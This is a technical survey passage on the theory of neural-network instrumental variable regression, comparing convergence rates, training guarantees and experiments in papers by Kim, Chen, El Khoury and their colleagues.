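Kim, Meunier and colleagues (2025), in *Optimality and Adaptivity of Deep Neural Features for Instrumental Variable Regression*, prove that this method can attain the minimax rate for the structural function itself. The target lies in a Besov space with smoothness $p$ and averaging exponent $\nu$, as in Zhang and Wang's theorem on parallel networks. Let $f_k$ be the projection of $f$ onto splines with grid size $2^{-k}$. The ill-posedness condition has two parts:

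$$\|A(f-f_k)\|\le C\,2^{-s_1k}\|f-f_k\|,\qquad \|Af_k\|\ge c\,2^{-s_0k}\|f_k\|.$$

The left inequality requires $A$ to shrink fine details by at least a certain factor, and the right one limits how much it can shrink coarser components. The sharpest result has $s_0=s_1=s$, which corresponds to singular values of order $j^{-s/d}$, the polynomial case in the previous section. The condition excludes the normal market example, whose singular values fall exponentially.

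If $\nu\ge2$ and $n_1$ is at least of order $n_2=n$, the expected L2 error is then of order

$$n^{-2p/(2p+2s+d)},$$

up to a logarithmic factor. The exponent follows from the usual balance. Splines with grid size $2^{-k}$ leave a squared bias of about $2^{-2pk}$. There are about $2^{dk}$ coefficients, each with noise of order $1/n$, and inverting $A$ multiplies this noise by up to $2^{2sk}$. The bias equals the total noise when $2^k=n^{1/(2p+2s+d)}$. With $s=0$ this is Stone's rate for ordinary regression.

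For $p=2$ and $d=4$, and with networks wide enough for the width to add no error, the rates compare with those of Liao and colleagues as follows, without constants or logarithms:

| $s$ | Liao and colleagues | Error at $n=10^8$ | Kim and colleagues | Error at $n=10^8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 0.0022 | $n^{-2/5}$ | 0.0006 |
| 2 | $n^{-1/4}$ | 0.010 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 0.0022 |
| 10 | $n^{-1/12}$ | 0.22 | $n^{-1/7}$ | 0.072 |

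In higher dimensions the comparison can reverse. With $d=10$, $p=2$ and $s=1$, the minimax rate is only $n^{-1/4}$. The faster rate of Liao and colleagues is consistent with this because they also assume that networks in a fixed ball can represent $f_\lambda$, which requires about five derivatives when $d=10$.

The first stage also requires every function $Af$, for $f$ in the target's Besov class, to have some smoothness $p'$ as a function of the $d_z$-dimensional instrument. The rate above requires the largest value compatible with the ill-posedness condition, $p'=(p+s)d_z/d$. With $p=s=2$ and $d=d_z=4$, this value is 4. If $p'$ were only 2, the bound would worsen from $n^{-1/3}$ to $n^{-1/4}$.

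The estimate must also be smooth, because the lower bound on $\|Af_k\|$ controls only components up to resolution $k$, and high-frequency errors in $f$ could go undetected in both stages. Kim and colleagues therefore restrict the Besov norm of the network or add it as a penalty. They use sigmoidal networks because these are smooth enough to have such a norm.

Learned features bring a faster rate when the target is smooth in some places and rough in others ($\nu<2$). Let $\Delta=d(1/\nu-1/2)$. Methods that are linear in the responses, which include kernel and spline versions of two-stage regression, cannot then converge faster than

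$$n^{-2(p-\Delta)/(2(p-\Delta)+2s+d)}$$

for the worst target. With $d=s=\nu=1$ and $p=2$, this exponent is 0.50, while the minimax exponent is 0.57. The neural method attains the minimax rate under an extended version of the ill-posedness condition. It also needs fewer first-stage observations, since the known optimal results for kernels require $n_1/n_2$ to go to infinity.

This result shows that the estimator of the structural function is consistent and gives a rate of convergence. However, the theorem assumes that both stages reach their global minimum, or come arbitrarily close to it. The second-stage objective contains the solution of another non-convex problem, so this assumption is even harder to justify than in ordinary regression.

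### Training both stages with noise

Chen and colleagues give a training guarantee by using mean-field Langevin dynamics in both stages. Each network is an average of bounded neurons, and stage $i$ uses weight decay of strength $\lambda_i'$ and entropy regularisation of strength $\lambda_i$, for $i=1,2$.

If the first stage returned $Af$ exactly, the second-stage objective would be convex in the distribution of neurons, because $Af$ is linear in that distribution. The regularised first stage is not linear, so convexity fails. Differentiating through its solution would also require second-order derivatives on the space of distributions. The paper avoids these derivatives by turning the first stage into a penalty. Let $F_1(f,h)$ be the regularised first-stage objective for a network $h$ that predicts $f(X)$, and let $F_2(f,h)$ be the second-stage objective with $h$ in place of $\hat Af$. The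 algorithm minimises

$$F_2(f,h)+\Lambda\Big[F_1(f,h)-\min_{g}F_1(f,g)\Big].$$

The bracketed term measures how far $h$ is from solving the first stage. As the multiplier $\Lambda$ goes to infinity, the problem becomes the original two-stage problem.

An inner loop trains two networks for the current $f$. One solves the first stage, and the other minimises the whole expression over $h$. The outer loop then updates $f$ using $\Lambda$ times the difference between them. If the inner networks could represent every function of the instrument and had no regularisation, they would be $Af$ and $(b+\Lambda Af)/(1+\Lambda)$. Their difference times $\Lambda$ is

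$$\frac{\Lambda}{1+\Lambda}(Af-b),$$

which is proportional to the ideal critic in the game of Liao and colleagues.

For the convergence theorem, take neurons with outputs and gradients of at most 1. Let $H_t$ be the expected gap between the outer objective per neuron after $t$ steps of size $\eta$ and its global minimum, and let $\alpha$ be the log-Sobolev constant. If $\lambda_1\lambda_2c\ge4\Lambda$ for some $c>0$ and the steps are small enough, then, up to constants,

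$$H_t\ \lesssim\ e^{-\alpha\lambda_2\eta t/4}H_0+\frac{\Lambda(1+1/\lambda_1)}{m}+c^2\alpha+E,$$

where $E$ collects the errors from the inner loop and the step size. The condition involving $c$ makes up for the missing convexity by requiring enough entropy. The required width of the outer network does not depend on $\alpha$, but the inner networks need a width proportional to $1/\alpha^2$, and $\alpha$ is exponentially small in $\Lambda^2/(\lambda_2\lambda_2')$.

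The generalisation theorem concerns the exact minimiser $f_\Lambda$ of the penalised problem on a finite sample. It assumes that $f^*$ is an infinitely wide network whose distribution of neurons has Kullback–Leibler divergence at most $M_2$ from a fixed normal distribution. The functions $Af$ must be networks of the same kind with divergence at most $M_1$, which is again a form of closedness. With responses in $[-1,1]$ and high probability,

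$$\|A(f_\Lambda-f^*)\|^2\ \lesssim\ \lambda_2M_2+\lambda_1M_1+\frac1{\lambda_1\Lambda}+\frac1{\sqrt{n_1}}+\sqrt{\frac{M_2+1/\lambda_2}{n_2}}.$$

This bounds only the projected error, because the paper makes no assumption about how strongly $A$ shrinks functions. If the two-sided condition of Kim and colleagues holds and the estimate has bounded smoothness $p$, a projected error of $\epsilon$ implies an L2 error of order $\epsilon^{p/(p+s)}$. For $p=2$ and $\epsilon=0.0001$, this rate is 0.01 when $s=2$ and 0.22 when $s=10$.

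### The conflict over the multiplier

Raising $\Lambda$ helps generalisation by reducing the term $1/(\lambda_1\Lambda)$, but it makes optimisation harder because the objective becomes less close to convex and $\alpha$ gets smaller. For example, raising $\Lambda$ from 0.3 to 3 divides that term by 10 but multiplies the exponent in $\alpha$ by 100.

No choice of the noise levels and the multiplier makes both bounds small. Converting the gap $H_t$ into an error in the network's output gives a bound on the squared error that is never below $16\Lambda/(\lambda_1\lambda_2)$. Two functions with values in $[-1,1]$ have a squared difference of at most 4, so this bound is informative only if $\Lambda<\lambda_1\lambda_2/4$. With noise levels of at most 1, $1/(\lambda_1\Lambda)$ is then larger than 4, the largest possible projected error. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not expect any such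 choice to eliminate the total error. The two theorems together therefore do not prove consistency, even in the projected sense.

The conflict may be milder in practice. With ideal inner networks, minimising over $h$ leaves

$$\frac{\Lambda}{2(1+\Lambda)}\|Af-b\|^2$$

plus the regularisation of $f$ and a constant. Every positive $\Lambda$ then gives the right objective, and a small value only makes the regularisation relatively stronger, by a factor of 4.3 at $\Lambda=0.3$.

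Chen and colleagues used this value in their experiment on offline policy evaluation, which estimates the long-run reward of a decision rule from recorded data. In the task, Cartpole, an agent moves a cart to balance a pole. The environment replaced the agent's action by a random one with probability 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, and the recorded data contained a further 10% of random actions. The networks had 50 hidden neurons, and training took 50,000 outer steps with 10 inner steps each. The error in the estimated policy value was comparable to that of deep feature regression and in some cases smaller. Training was also more stable, with batches of 32 observations instead of 1,024.

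These settings are far outside the range covered by the convergence guarantee. With $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=0.01$, the multiplier is 12,000 times too large for the output bound to be informative. With weight decay of $10^{-5}$, the formula for $\alpha$ gives a value below $e^{-10{,}000{,}000}$. The result therefore shows that the algorithm can work but does not test the theory.

Policy evaluation can also be easier than a typical instrumental variable problem. The value function $Q$ solves $(I-\delta P)Q=\bar r$, where $\delta$ is the discount factor, $P$ averages over the next state and action, and $\bar r$ is the expected reward. If the data follow the policy's stationary distribution, $P$ cannot increase a function's norm, so inverting $I-\delta P$ multiplies the squared error by at most $1/(1-\delta)^2$. This limit is 10,000 at $\delta=0.99$. Inverting a compact $A$ usually has no such limit.

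### Two regressions and a stationary point

The most recent of the four papers returns to fixed features but gives explicit rates in both sample sizes. El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks*, study bilevel problems, in which an outer objective depends on the solution of an inner one. Two-stage regression is an example. Their structural function $f_\theta$ is a smooth model with $q$ parameters in a bounded convex set, and the gradient of the outer objective is

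$$\mathbf E\big[(Af_\theta-b)(Z)\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(X)\big].$$

The factor $Af_\theta-b$ is again the ideal critic, which two separate regressions estimate here. One network estimates $b$ only once, from $n_2$ observations, because $b$ does not depend on $\theta$. Another network re-estimates $Af_\theta$ at each outer step, always from the same $n_1$ observations. An average over a fresh batch of $n_g$ observations then replaces the outer average.

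Let $e_A$ be the expected L2 error in estimating $Af_\theta$ at the worst $\theta$, and $e_b$ the expected L2 error in estimating $b$. After $t$ outer steps of size $\eta$, the average squared length of the projected gradient is at most of order

$$\frac1{\eta t}+\frac{\eta}{n_g}+e_A+e_b.$$

More steps reduce the optimisation term, and smaller steps or larger batches reduce the sampling noise. Only better regressions reduce the last two terms.

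For these regressions, El Khoury and colleagues use shallow ReLU networks with biases and zero initial output, trained by gradient flow with early stopping. The source conditions require $b$ to have exponent $r_b$ relative to the NTK, and all the functions $Af_\theta$ to have exponent $r_A$ with a common bound. Both exponents must lie between $1/(2d+2)$ and 1, where $d$ is now the dimension of the instrument. With $\gamma=d/(d+1)$ and stopping times $n_1^{1/(2r_A+\gamma)}$ and $n_2^{1/(2r_b+\gamma)}$,

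$$e_A\lesssim q^4(\log n_1)^4\,n_1^{-2r_A/(2r_A+\gamma)},\qquad e_b\lesssim(\log n_2)^4\,n_2^{-2r_b/(2r_b+\gamma)}.$$

These are, up to logarithmic factors, the minimax rates for the two regressions, and they hold at every width above some polynomial in the sample size. To bound the expected error, the proof sets a network's output to zero on rare events where the kernel comparison could fail.

The slower regression determines the total error, so the two sample sizes should satisfy

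$$n_1^{-2r_A/(2r_A+\gamma)}\approx n_2^{-2r_b/(2r_b+\gamma)}.$$

If the exponents of $n_1$ and $n_2$ are 0.51 and 0.59, for example, about 6,500 observations for $b$ are enough to match 25,600 for $Af_\theta$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

These source conditions describe functions of the instrument, not the structural function. A strongly smoothing $A$ makes them easier to satisfy, but makes the source condition of Liao and colleagues harder to satisfy. The theorem can rely on such conditions because it never inverts $A$, but it guarantees only approximate stationarity, the weakest of the three guarantees. The factor $q^4$, already about $10^{11}$ at 600 weights, also makes the result unsuitable for a large structural network, so the structural model stays small and the over-parameterised networks estimate only the two regression functions.

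Experiments by El Khoury and colleagues support the predicted rates for stationarity. They used two-dimensional inputs, a model with four parameters and networks of width 8,000. The regression functions contained cusps of the form $\|x-c\|^a$ with $a=0.05$, 0.25 or 0.45, for which the theory predicts exponents of 0.51, 0.56 and 0.59. As one sample size rose from 100 to 25,600, the squared gradient fell at about the predicted rates, after El Khoury and colleagues subtracted a constant for the terms that do not depend on that sample size. Subtracting it makes agreement easier, because an offset changes the slope on a logarithmic scale. The responses did not come from any $f_\theta$ in the model, so there was no structural function to recover.

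In a second experiment, El Khoury and colleagues left the kernel regime by scaling the networks with $1/m$ and varying the initial weights. The test losses of both stages were lowest when both networks started with small weights, and large initial weights in the network for $b$ alone were enough to worsen the results. They interpret this as a benefit of feature learning that depends on both stages together. The evidence is preliminary, since each stage had only 100 training points and 20 test points. Their theory does not cover this regime.
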